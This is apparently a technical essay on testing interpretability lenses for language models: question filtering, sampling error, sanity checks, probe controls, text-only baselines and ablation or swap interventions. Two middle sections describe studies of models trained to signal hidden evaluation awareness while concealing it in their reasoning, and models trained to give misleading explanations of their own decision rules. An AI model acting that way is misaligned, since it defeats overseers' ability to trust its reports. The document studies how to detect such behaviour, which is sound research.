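| Number of legs on the animal that spins webs | spider | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 | Keep |
| Color of the planet fourth from the Sun | Mars | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | Drop: guessable |
| Capital of the country where sushi originated | Japan | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | Drop: related pair |
| Spouse of the performer of "Imagine" | Lennon | 10 | 10 | 9 | 7 | Drop: shortcut |
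| Chemical symbol of the metal that is liquid at room temperature | mercury | 10 | 10 | 8 | 1 | Keep |
| Number of strings on the instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays | cello | 9 | 10 | 6 | 2 | Keep |
| Atomic number of the gas in party balloons | helium | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 | Keep |
| Continent of the country that won the first football World Cup | Uruguay | 9 | 10 | 3 | 1 | Keep |
| Atomic number of the metal that covers the Statue of Liberty | copper | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | Set aside as a failure |
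| Third letter of the capital of France | Paris | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Drop: second fact unknown |

Five questions remain, with combined scores from 3 to 10. Their average pass rate is 64 percent, the same as for the original ten, so average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a set of questions is suitable. The model did best on the question about spiders and the three questions about Mars, Japan and Lennon that had to be removed.

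Ten wordings give only a rough estimate of a question's pass rate. A model with a true pass rate of 20 percent on a question would get 3 or more of the ten right about a third of the time. Selection also favours questions on which the model happened to score well, so it will usually do slightly worse on new wordings of the kept questions. Anyone who wants to report the model's accuracy on the final set should measure it again.

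The procedure requires many candidates. If it keeps half of them, a set of 100 requires 200 candidates, and holding back half of that set leaves 50 for the final test.

### What the filter costs

Questions that a model answers correctly tend to concern well-known subjects, and their intermediates may be unusually easy to read. A lens that does well on these questions may do worse when an auditor studies a prompt that is difficult for the model.

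Filtering also complicates comparisons between models. The R-lens post reports that the R-lens's advantage over the J-lens grew with model size. Within each model, the comparison is fair because both lenses were tested on the same questions. But larger models answer more questions correctly, so their filtered sets probably include harder questions, which could explain part of the trend. Also reporting scores on the questions that all the models answered correctly would help separate the effect of model size from that of question difficulty.

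A strict filter can leave very few questions. Suppose a lens finds the intermediate in 60 percent of 30 items. The 95 percent margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{30}}\approx 0.175$$

or about 17 points either way. With 100 items it is about 10 points, and with 300 about 6. Anthropic's swap test used 50 two-hop prompts and succeeded on 54 percent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent with Sonnet 4.5. If each prompt gave one trial, the margins were about 14 and 13 points, so the difference between the two models could be due to chance.

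Two lenses tested on the same items can be compared more precisely, because only the items on which they disagree matter. But 30 items can still leave the result uncertain. If the J-lens finds six intermediates that the logit lens misses, and misses one that the logit lens finds, it leads by 17 points. Two equally good lenses would split seven disagreements at least this unevenly one time in eight.

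Sampling more answers to the same questions doesn't solve this. For its ablation test, the R-lens post sampled eight answers to each of 30 questions, before and after the ablation. The margin at 60 percent would be about 6 points if all 240 answers in one condition were independent, and about 17 if the eight answers to each question always agreed. The true margin is somewhere in between. Repeated runs are still useful because they show how much of a result is due to random sampling. Braintrust found that the same 13 pairs gave an accuracy difference of −0.077 (one pair lost) with one random seed and −0.462 (six pairs lost) with another.

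The filter also discards wrong answers, which can be informative. If a lens shows the intermediate on 80 percent of correct answers, that result is more convincing when the rate on wrong answers is only 30 percent, because a readout that just associates "planet" with "Mars" would show the intermediate equally often on both. When the intermediate is missing on a wrong answer, this suggests that the model failed to retrieve the first fact. When it is present, the model probably failed at a later step, as Biran and colleagues often found.

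The French prompt about the season after summer is an example. Qwen3.5-0.8B usually gets it wrong, so a filter would remove it. But the two lenses differ clearly on it. In the middle layers, the J-lens ranked "season" and "summer" near the top of its lists, while the logit lens ranked both at 999 or worse.

It therefore makes sense to keep a separate group of questions on which the model knows both facts but usually fails to combine them, such as the one about the Statue of Liberty. These shouldn't count towards the main score, because nobody knows in advance whether their intermediates are present. Comparisons between right and wrong answers have to use different questions or wordings, because samples from one prompt share the same activations before the first answer token, and a lens applied there returns the same list for both.

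### Finding the cause of a low score

A lens may score badly on a carefully chosen set because the code has a bug, the model can't do the task, the questions or answer key are faulty, or the method doesn't work on this model. The score alone isn't enough to tell which, so the table gives a further test for distinguishing each pair of explanations.

| Possible causes | Further test | How to interpret it |
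|---|---|---|
| Bug or incapable model | Run a trusted lens for the same model on the same questions | If it finds the intermediates, suspect a bug. If it also fails and the model answers wrongly, suspect the model. |
| Bug or faulty test set | Run the new lens on prompts for which a trusted lens has a known score | A lower score points to a bug. A matching score points to the new questions. |
| Bug or failing method | Check the derivatives and compare the matrix with a trusted lens | A mismatch under the same settings points to a bug. If the lenses match and both score badly, suspect the method. |
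| Incapable model or faulty test set | Ask the model the single facts and the combined question, and read some of the lists | Wrong answers to clear questions point to the model. Correct guesses, or good synonyms near the top of the lists, point to the test set. |
| Incapable model or failing method | Apply a different kind of readout to the same activations | If it finds the intermediate, the method missed it. If nothing finds it and the model answers wrongly, suspect the model. |
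| Faulty test set or failing method | Write new questions with more accepted words and less closely related answers | If the score rises, the old set was at fault. If it stays low while another readout succeeds, suspect the method. |

Several of these tests need a trusted lens, and public ones now exist for many open models. For Qwen 3.6 27B, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* has a lens with the same settings as Nanda's replication. Solarkyle's *jspace lenses* has another, made with 100 WikiText prompts, and records the exact version of the model. The *jacobian-lens* folder on Hugging Face has more, fitted with Anthropic's library. Running two published lenses on the same questions also shows how much the score varies between them.

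A wrong answer doesn't prove that the intermediate was absent, so a second readout matters even when the model does badly. The R-lens post gives examples of the R-lens finding concepts that the J-lens missed. On the token "sushi", the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2 and the J-lens only at layer 14. On "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first at around layer 5, while the J-lens never ranked it in the top 1,000. The post also trained probes to tell apart ten concepts of the same kind, such as ten famous athletes. The probes usually succeeded at earlier layers than either lens. This is good evidence that early layers contain concepts that the J-lens cannot read, though choosing among ten athletes is much easier than picking from a whole vocabulary.

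There are mathematical reasons to expect the J-lens to fail most often in early layers. Yan and colleagues show that the average derivative equals the slope of the best linear prediction of the later state if the activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Real activations don't follow one exactly, and the remaining layers aren't linear, so the lens has an error from each source. Yan and colleagues measured both errors in Qwen3-8B and found that they shrank towards the output. If a lens finds intermediates in late layers but not in early ones where a probe succeeds, these errors are probably the reason, but they don't explain a lens that fails at every depth.

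A faulty matrix is unlikely to explain the near-zero scores on Qwen3.5-0.8B, because the same lens did well on typos and order of operations. The program could still be reading the wrong position on the association and poetry prompts. If it isn't, the problem is in the model, the answer key or the method. An easy first check would be to ask the model to name the theme of each passage and write the second line of each couplet. The failure on GPT-2 in *J-Lens* is harder to diagnose, because without a test on known intermediates, nobody can tell whether the model is limited or the method doesn't work on it.

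Nanda, Blank and Bhatia couldn't tell why poetry and arithmetic failed on Qwen 3.6 27B, and suggest either their own error or the model's weaker abilities. For arithmetic, results on smaller models make an error more likely. The J-lens found many of the intermediates in Anthropic's arithmetic prompts on Qwen3.5-0.8B, and Yan and colleagues also found them on Qwen3-8B, so a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family should be able to do such sums. The new questions may have been unsuitable, for example if they used two-digit intermediates, which many tokenizers split. The smaller-model results concern only reading, so they don't explain a failed swap. Running Anthropic's released prompts through a published lens for Qwen 3.6 27B would show whether the problem was in the new questions.

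The smaller model's poetry score is too low to help. But Nanda's review includes a sample in which Qwen 3.6 27B continues a poem and rhymes "days" with "stays". The team selected this sample by hand, and it shows only that the model can rhyme. The poetry test requires the model to choose the rhyme before it starts the line, but it could have found this one when it reached the last word.

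## Comparing the readout with baselines, controls and an upper bound

Even if a lens finds the intermediate on 60 percent of a well-chosen set of questions, that score may have little to do with the model's reasoning. Some methods return sensible output even for an untrained network. A readout trained on labelled examples can memorise the labels, and one that writes sentences can produce a plausible answer from the prompt alone. A low score could mean either that the method failed or that the activations never contained the concept. Researchers have developed a comparison for each of these possibilities, mostly for methods older than the J-lens.

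### Networks with random weights

The random-weight test comes from research on image classifiers. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly led a classifier to its decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and compared the maps from before and after. They randomised the whole network at once, then layer by layer cumulatively, and also each layer alone with the others unchanged. If a map explains what the network learned, it should change when the weights do. For example, the gradient of the function *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ passes the test because it is (*w*₁, *w*₂), which changes with the weights.

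According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, the popular methods guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed sanity checks because their maps didn't depend on the model's weights or training data, although both did well on other measures.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the outcome depends on the images. When images had several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for the trained network looked clearly different from its maps for a random network. If an image has only one object, a method has little else to highlight, so its maps may look alike whatever the weights. Testing a lens on a prompt about a single topic has a similar problem, because almost any related word will look like a success.

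In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the test to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are learned dictionaries of directions. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random versions of the same models. One version drew new weights from a Gaussian distribution with the mean and variance of each trained matrix. Another did the same but kept the trained embeddings, and a third used the model's weights from before training. As a negative control, they ran the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, which removed even the information about which token it was.

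To score an SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation for each of 100 directions, based on texts that activated that direction. It then used the explanation to judge whether marks in other texts were on the right tokens. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the negative control stayed near chance. The trained and random scores were further apart in the smallest model.

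Part of the explanation may be that a random network preserves the structure of its input. Suppose an activation is *x* = *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are concept directions and only a few entries of *z* are nonzero. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of *z* are active. An SAE could therefore learn a direction for the token "Mars" from a network that has learned nothing about planets. Heap and colleagues found signs of this when they measured how many different tokens activated each direction. In the trained model, directions in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens than those in earlier layers, whereas most directions in the random models responded to one or a few tokens at every depth.

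Critics mostly accepted the numbers but disputed their importance. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that a direction active on a single token is the easiest kind to explain, so automated scoring will rate it highly in any network. Another reply, in the thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, said that several interpretability researchers consider the results valid but partly due to the scoring method. Heap and colleagues similarly argue only that the average explanation score can't show that SAEs learn more from trained models. They don't deny that SAEs do.

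Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature its direction. The researchers fixed one of the two at random values and trained the other. Most of their experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The table gives scores for individual SAE settings, so scores are comparable only within a row.

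| Measure | Fully trained | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Classifying a concept from one feature (chance is 0.50) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, citing scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for explanations, 0.69 against 0.72 for classification and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing facts. But the 0.73 came from a baseline that was only partly random, and both fully random baselines did clearly worse at changing facts. In the partly random baseline, each direction could move during training as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. That leaves room for a lot of learning, because a vector of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting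 point can have a component of 0.6 in a new direction, while two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The classification score is better evidence for their conclusion, because completely random directions did as well as trained ones. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, one will often fit a concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of four SAE designs reconstructed 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them common ones. The team presents its findings as a criticism of the measures, not of SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the standard suite of SAE measures and reached a similar view of two of them. Both failed several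 checks, and Chanin advises against using them.

The Olmo developer's comparison is a partial random-weight test of the J-lens. After subtracting the pass-through, the lens of a random model had almost nothing in common with that of the trained one. This shows that the matrix depends on training, but not that the words the lens reads out do. To test the words, a researcher could keep the real model and its activations, shuffle the entries of *J* − *I*, and rerun the multihop questions. If the shuffled lens scored as well as the real one, the derivatives would be contributing nothing. The logit lens is a harder baseline to beat than the shuffled lens, because it omits *J* − *I* and so adds no noise.

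### Probes that memorise their labels

A supervised probe can succeed because its training taught it the task, even if the model doesn't represent the answer. Hewitt and Liang proposed a control for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) shows how to build one for parts of speech. The researcher assigns each distinct word a random part of speech and uses that label wherever the word occurs, so "walk" might always be labelled an adjective. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

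Suppose two probes have to tell from an activation whether a dish comes from Europe. For the control task, the researcher tosses a coin for each dish and uses the result as its label every time the dish appears. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Probe | Real labels | Coin-toss labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 90% | 58% | 32 points |
| Large neural network | 94% | 89% | 5 points |

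The neural network is more accurate, but it could have got most of its accuracy by memorising dishes, so the linear probe is better evidence that the activations represent where a dish comes from. Hewitt and Liang found a milder version of this contrast on parts of speech, where linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy. Low selectivity means that we can't tell what the probe relied on, as Barez and colleagues explain. The model may still have the information.

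*Probing via Prompting* (2022), which studies a different kind of probe, questions whether control tasks measure what they should. Its probe scored 74.48 percent on the random parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe tested, but another experiment in the paper had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper therefore challenges the assumption that a representation can't help with random labels. An activation at "walk" usually identifies the word, and a probe needs this information to look up the random label. A simple alternative is to test the probe on dishes absent from the training data. Memorised labels are then useless, and a probe trained on labels set by coin tosses should score 50 percent.

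A control can also target a particular confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would succeed when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position, which preserved the success rate at each position but removed any other link between activations and labels.

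The study measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The real probes beat the position control by an average AUC difference of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected much more than position.

The J-lens cannot memorise labels, because its matrix comes from derivatives on unrelated text. But a researcher who tries many ways of scoring its output and reports the best one is fitting the method to the labels. If a researcher tests 18 independent, uninformative readouts, each on 15 positive and 15 negative cases, the best will have an AUC of about 0.70 on average.

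### Descriptions that could come from the prompt

Methods that describe activations in sentences need a baseline that uses only the input text. If a describer receives the activation at "Paris" and outputs that the city is in France, the activation may have conveyed only the word "Paris", and the describer may have filled in the rest from its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested whether describers could do existing evaluation tasks from the original text alone. On some tasks they could, and the descriptions seemed to add nothing beyond the input. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that a method reads information found only inside the model. The paper also tested whether one model could describe the activations of an unrelated one (Llama 3 to Ministral), and concluded that this needs more work.

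A better test uses facts about the model that the prompt doesn't reveal, such as whether it has recognised that it is being tested. Normally nobody knows whether it has, so Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to signal it. They fine-tuned the model on invented documents about a family of AI models that add the symbol § to a reply whenever they believe they are under evaluation. Further training discouraged it from mentioning evaluation or the symbol in its written reasoning.

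The symbol seems to track how the model represents its situation. The model produced it on 99.7 percent of questions from the exam benchmark MMLU and on 5 percent of harmful requests from HarmBench. When the system prompt said that the conversation was an evaluation, the HarmBench rate rose to 94.3 percent. When the prompt said the opposite, the rate fell below 1 percent on every dataset the researchers tried. The symbol tracks signs of an exam question more closely than signs that a harmful request is a test, so it labels one kind of awareness.

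Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from activations taken before the model produced it. One of their methods was an activation oracle, a copy of the original model fine-tuned to answer questions about an activation inserted into its first layer. They asked the oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment, and compared the scores of the two answers. As a baseline, they switched off the adapter (the small set of weights added in fine-tuning), turning the oracle back into the original model. The table gives the AUC at a position just before the reasoning begins.

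| Dataset | Adapter off | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user messages) | 0.431 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.196 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.294 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.512 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.362 | 0.632 |

The comparison in which the oracle seems to have a large advantage uses the wording and layer that suited the oracle best out of 18 options. When Donnelly and colleagues instead chose the best option for the model without the adapter, that model's median rose to 0.580. They conclude that the oracle adds little.

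The oracle's advantage may be even smaller, because an AUC below 0.5 means that the scores rank the cases backwards, and reversing them turns 0.196 into 0.804. If we reverse the whole adapter-off column, its scores become 0.569, 0.804, 0.706 and 0.488, with a median of 0.638, slightly above the oracle's. An auditor would need some labelled cases to discover this reversal. But the original model could already extract about as much information from the activations as the oracle, and fine-tuning mainly corrected the direction of its answers.

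Switching off the adapter doesn't test whether the activations are necessary, because the original model still receives them. Without them, it would receive the same question every time and score exactly 0.5. To find out whether the activations help, a researcher has to compare the oracle with a model that receives only the prompt. Such a baseline can be strong. The BBH prompts all begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973.

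The J-lens did somewhat better than the oracle in the same study. The lens's best readout added up its probabilities for words about evaluation and compared them with those for words about deployment. The median AUC was 0.717, versus 0.661 for the best linear probe. This readout was the best of 22, however, and its AUC ranged from 0.821 on WildChat to 0.516 on Triggers. On BBH it scored 0.777, far below the first-word rule.

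A reader of Nanda's review tested the J-lens against a text baseline, using a published lens for Qwen2.5-7B. The task was to detect when a model had silently followed a hint in the question. The lens reached an AUC of 0.746 on held-out data, while a classifier that counted words in the transcript reached 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set beforehand. This informal result on one model doesn't settle whether the lens is more useful than reading the transcript.

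Agreement with another readout is a weak check if that readout is unreliable or shares the first one's errors. For example, Anthropic checked the J-lens's measurements of evaluation awareness against a natural language autoencoder, in which one model describes an activation in text and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that text. The two methods agreed. Nanda thinks this is some evidence for both, but he isn't convinced that these autoencoders detect evaluation awareness well. He also notes that both methods rely on the structure of the model's embeddings, so they could share errors.

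### Better questioning in disguise

If a researcher uses an internal readout to discover a hidden rule that the model would have explained when asked, the readout gets credit for information the researcher could have got without it. *Pando*, by Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, calls this the elicitation confounder and presents a benchmark designed to control for it.

The experiment used 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, each trained to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each copy followed a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts, for example the price and the color. Some copies learned to explain their rule correctly, some learned no explanation, and some learned to give a confident explanation based on entirely different facts. An agent built from GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 saw ten decisions and had to predict others. In most conditions, it also received the output of one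 interpretability tool. The table gives the agent's accuracy in percent, with a margin of error of about two percentage points for each figure.

| Extra information | No explanation trained | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
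| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |

When the model explained itself honestly, asking it worked at least as well as any internal method. When it didn't, only gradients and relevance patching (a modified gradient method) gave consistent gains. The logit lens and the SAE never changed accuracy by more than about a point.

The argument also has a mathematical form. Let *D* be the ten observed decisions, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new case and *Y* the model's decision on it. The best possible accuracy with the tool exceeds the best possible accuracy without it by at most

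$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

where *I* is the information that the tool provides about the decision beyond everything else the agent knows. If an honest explanation already determines the decision, *I* is zero and no tool can help. A gain of five points requires at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats, which is less than a hundredth of a bit per decision. The bound therefore rules out gains from redundant tools, but a tool can provide much more information than this without being useful in practice.

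Zhong and colleagues also examined whether a tool's score for each fact in the prompt depended on whether the rule used that fact. With the logit lens, which fact was being scored explained 47 percent of the variation in scores, and whether the rule used it explained only another 2 percent. The lens gave "color" much the same score whether or not the rule used color. With relevance patching, the corresponding figures were 3 percent and 56 percent.

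*Pando* didn't test the J-lens, and its task differs from finding an intermediate. All ten facts are in the prompt, and the agent has to learn which of them matter, so the result doesn't show that the logit lens can't find "Mars". The benchmark also has floor and ceiling effects. Most methods scored above 92 percent when the rules used one fact, and all of them scored between 57 and 61 percent when the rules used four. A simple program, built on the correct assumption that the rules were decision trees, searched for trees consistent with the ten examples. It scored between 76 and 79 percent without any access to the model's internals. This was close to the score of relevance patching, the best internal tool, so the correct assumption about the form of the rule helped almost as much as that tool did.

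### Whether there was anything to find

The J-lens returns mostly noise in early layers, either because those layers contain no concepts that a word could describe or because the lens fails to read them. A more sensitive readout can help to decide between these explanations, and the R-lens is an attempt to build one. Its developers suspected that errors accumulate as the backward pass goes through many layers, making the J-lens least accurate in the earliest layers. They borrowed three changes from relevance patching.

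The normalisation at the start of each block divides an activation by its overall size. If the activation grows without changing direction, the normalised result stays the same, so the exact derivative along its direction is zero. The R-lens treats the size as a constant, which keeps this part of the signal.

Another change concerns the function SiLU(*z*) = *z*σ(*z*), where σ(*z*) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Its exact derivative is

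$$\sigma(z) + z\,\sigma(z)\,(1-\sigma(z))$$

and the R-lens keeps only the first term. At *z* = −2 the exact derivative is −0.09 and the R-lens uses 0.12, so even the sign differs. The remaining term, σ(*z*), is the function's output divided by its input. It therefore describes how much the whole input contributes to the output, while the derivative describes the effect of a tiny change.

The last change applies where a block multiplies two signals, *a* and *b*. Multiplying each signal by the product's derivative with respect to that signal and adding the results gives *ab* + *ba*, which counts the product twice, so the R-lens assigns half of the product to each signal. It leaves attention unchanged. For tested models that send each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks (experts), the developers also froze the choice of experts. Where one expert was always active, they multiplied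 its output by a constant and tried several values. If they chose the constant on the same prompts they used for testing, the results for those models would be slightly too good.

The developers tested both lenses on five of Anthropic's six kinds of prompt, leaving out order of operations. They wrote their own similar prompts, such as "We made a reservation at our favorite resturant". Their main score was pass@10 averaged over layers and prompt types, so a lens that finds a concept at an earlier layer gets a higher score. This suits the question about early layers better than counting a hit at any layer.

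The R-lens beat the J-lens on all but the smallest model of each type, both over the first half of the layers and over all of them. Its lead was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. At the end of "Michael Jordan", the R-lens showed "basketball" at layer 4 and the J-lens showed it at layer 20. At the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, while the J-lens never showed it at that token. The R-lens also returned far fewer meaningless fragments in early layers, though many of its early words just repeated or resembled the current token, such as "fifth" after "fourth".

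The developers then removed the intermediate concept's direction at the second-to-last token on 30 multihop questions and measured the loss in accuracy. On nearly all models, removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens or logit lens direction. The exceptions were two smaller mixture-of-experts models when the developers intervened only in the first half of the layers. Removing a direction can damage a model in ways unrelated to the concept, so the experiment needs controls that remove random directions. Still, the result makes it less likely that the R-lens finds words the model never uses.

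The developers used their ten-way probes, such as the one for famous athletes, to estimate how early any readout could succeed. They treated the first layer at which a probe reached at least 99 percent accuracy as a rough upper bound on what a lens could achieve. The R-lens came closer to this layer than the J-lens did. For landmarks, it succeeded at an earlier layer than the probe, so the bound is not strict. A probe that fails may have had too little training data, and 99 percent accuracy is a stricter standard than a place in a list of ten words.

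A successful probe may not show much either. The token "Jordan" and its neighbour already identify the athlete, so a probe could tell ten athletes apart by their names before the model retrieves anything about them. A control task that gave the ten athletes random labels would reveal this, because the probe would do just as well and its selectivity would be zero. A probe for the athlete's sport, tested on athletes excluded from its training data, would better indicate when "basketball" becomes available.

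The developers conclude that early layers do contain concepts that the J-lens misses. The evidence is good for some concepts: a method with no access to the answer found "basketball" long before the J-lens did, and found "against" at a token where the J-lens never did. The evidence is weaker for intermediate steps such as "Japan", which the R-lens showed at the word "sushi" by layer 2, when the model has hardly begun to process the question. Sushi and Japan occur together so often that the link may already be present in the token's embedding. Running the R-lens on a sentence that mentions sushi but doesn't ask about a country would help test this. If "Japan" appeared equally early there, the R-lens would be detecting an association that the model may or may not go on to use.

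### Cases where the concept is absent

A more sensitive lens may also produce more false positives. The pass@10 scores for the R-lens count only hits on concepts that should be present, so a readout can raise its score by returning popular words more often. To measure false positives, a researcher needs cases where the concept is known to be absent.

A set of multihop questions already contains these cases, because each question's intermediate is absent from most of the others. The researcher can look for "Mars" in the readouts for questions about spiders, cellos and helium. If the lens puts the correct intermediate in its top ten on 60 percent of questions, and an intermediate from an unrelated question there 3 percent of the time, it clearly distinguishes the questions. Closely related questions are a harder test. If "Mars" also appears when the question is about the third planet from the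 Sun, the lens may detect only that the topic is planets.

A false-positive rate of 3 percent can still be too high for an auditor. If the model recognises that it is being tested in 100 of 10,000 conversations, a lens with a 60 percent detection rate flags 60 of them, but also 297 of the other 9,900, so only 17 percent of its flags are correct. Auditors also tend to look for many words at once. If each of 20 alarming words has an independent 3 percent chance of appearing in the readout by accident, at least one will appear in 46 percent of ordinary conversations.

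The hint experiment on Qwen2.5-7B included a negative control, which used the same questions without the hints but kept the labels from the versions with hints. The model had no hints to follow, so a detector that responds only to hidden behaviour should have scored 0.5. The lens scored 0.591, with an interval from 0.532 to 0.659. The author counts this as chance and reports that the lens didn't falsely detect hidden behaviour. But the whole interval is above 0.5, which suggests that the questions themselves contained some clue to the labels. The lens's score of 0.746 on the real task should therefore be compared with about 0.59 rather than 0.5.

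For concepts such as evaluation awareness, it is hard to find cases where the concept is certainly absent. Even on ordinary user messages from WildChat, the trained model in the study by Donnelly and colleagues added its symbol to 14.8 percent of replies. Some of these users may have been testing the chatbot or asking questions that looked like a test, so treating every alarm on such data as false would make a good detector look worse than it is. Telling the model that it is not under evaluation almost eliminated the symbol, which gives a cleaner negative set. But a lens might simply repeat the word "evaluation" from that instruction, so the instruction would have to convey the same thing without the words the auditor is looking for.

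## Intervening on the concept to see whether the model uses it

A readout can beat every baseline and still show a concept that the model doesn't use. Later layers read the residual stream through weight matrices. If those matrices map a direction to zero, information stored along it can't affect the output, even if a probe can easily decode it.

A model may also use a concept for one task and not for another. In an experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude read sentences that implied a country, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. It then had to name either that country or a different one. Gurnee and colleagues removed the direction for the implied country ("France" in this example) in the early part of the middle layers. Claude could still name the implied country when asked to, but when told to name a different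 one, it gave the implied country about five times as often as before. A list of decoded words would not show this difference.

### Ablation and swap

Let *h* be an activation and *v* the lens's vector for a concept. An ablation removes the component of *h* along *v* and leaves everything perpendicular to *v* unchanged:

$$h' = h - \frac{v\cdot h}{v\cdot v}\,v$$

Steering adds a multiple of *v* instead, and a negative multiple pushes the activation away from the concept.

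A swap needs two vectors, one for the source concept *s* and one for the target *t*. Put them side by side as the columns of a matrix *V*, and compute the coordinates

$$c = V^{\dagger}h = (V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}h$$

These are the amounts of the two vectors that together come closest to *h*. The swap exchanges the two amounts:

$$h' = h + (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s)$$

If both coordinates are small, this changes almost nothing, so a swap can only work where the source concept is already present.

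### A swap in two dimensions

Suppose the vectors for Mars and Neptune are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the activation is (3, 1). The coordinates are 3 and 1, and the swap gives (1, 3).

Vectors for related words often overlap. Keep Mars at (1, 0), but let Neptune be (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1 and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with Mars. The activation (3.6, 0.8) is three times the Mars vector plus the Neptune vector, so its coordinates are again 3 and 1. The swap gives

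$$1\cdot(1,\,0) + 3\cdot(0.6,\,0.8) = (2.8,\,2.4)$$

Before the swap, the inner products with the two vectors were 3.6 for Mars and 2.8 for Neptune. Afterwards they are 2.8 and 3.6.

A programmer might use these inner products as the coordinates, which is correct only when the vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. In the example, the swap would then give (3.28, 1.44), and Mars would still have the larger inner product, 3.28 to 3.12. For two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity ρ, the mistake multiplies the change by 1 − ρ, here 0.4. It therefore most weakens swaps between closely related concepts, which are the swaps that multihop tests use.

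The lengths of the vectors matter too. If the Neptune vector were twice as long, the correct formula would give (4.1, 4.8), and the activation's component along Neptune would be 6.3 instead of 3.6. Scaling both vectors to the same length first avoids this.

Ablating a concept also affects any concept that overlaps with it. Removing Mars from (3.6, 0.8) leaves (0, 0.8), which lowers the inner product with Neptune from 2.8 to 0.64. A drop in performance after an ablation could therefore come from the loss of a neighbouring concept.

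Experimenters often swap coordinates at every token position and over a band of layers, because later layers might otherwise rebuild the original concept from the prompt. But a swap is its own inverse, so a second swap at the next layer would largely undo the first. The code should therefore clamp the edited activation, which means taking the coordinates from an unmodified run and holding the activation at the exchanged values.

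### Results on Claude

Gurnee and colleagues first compared the three lenses by ablating each lens's direction for the intermediate and measuring the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after. On multihop prompts, ablating J-lens directions caused about twice the divergence of ablating logit-lens or tuned-lens directions. The paper's text describes ablation at the readout position only, but a figure caption describes it at all positions, so a replication should try both.

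A large divergence shows that the edit changed the output, but not that the change was the right one. J-lens vectors also come from derivatives of late activations, so we expect them to move the output more than most directions do. A swap is a harder test because it has to make one particular new answer the model's top prediction.

Swapping the concept "spider" for "ant" changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6 on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Across 50 two-hop prompts, each with a random target concept from the same category, swaps succeeded 70 percent of the time on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions succeeded substantially less often on both models and on Haiku 4.5.

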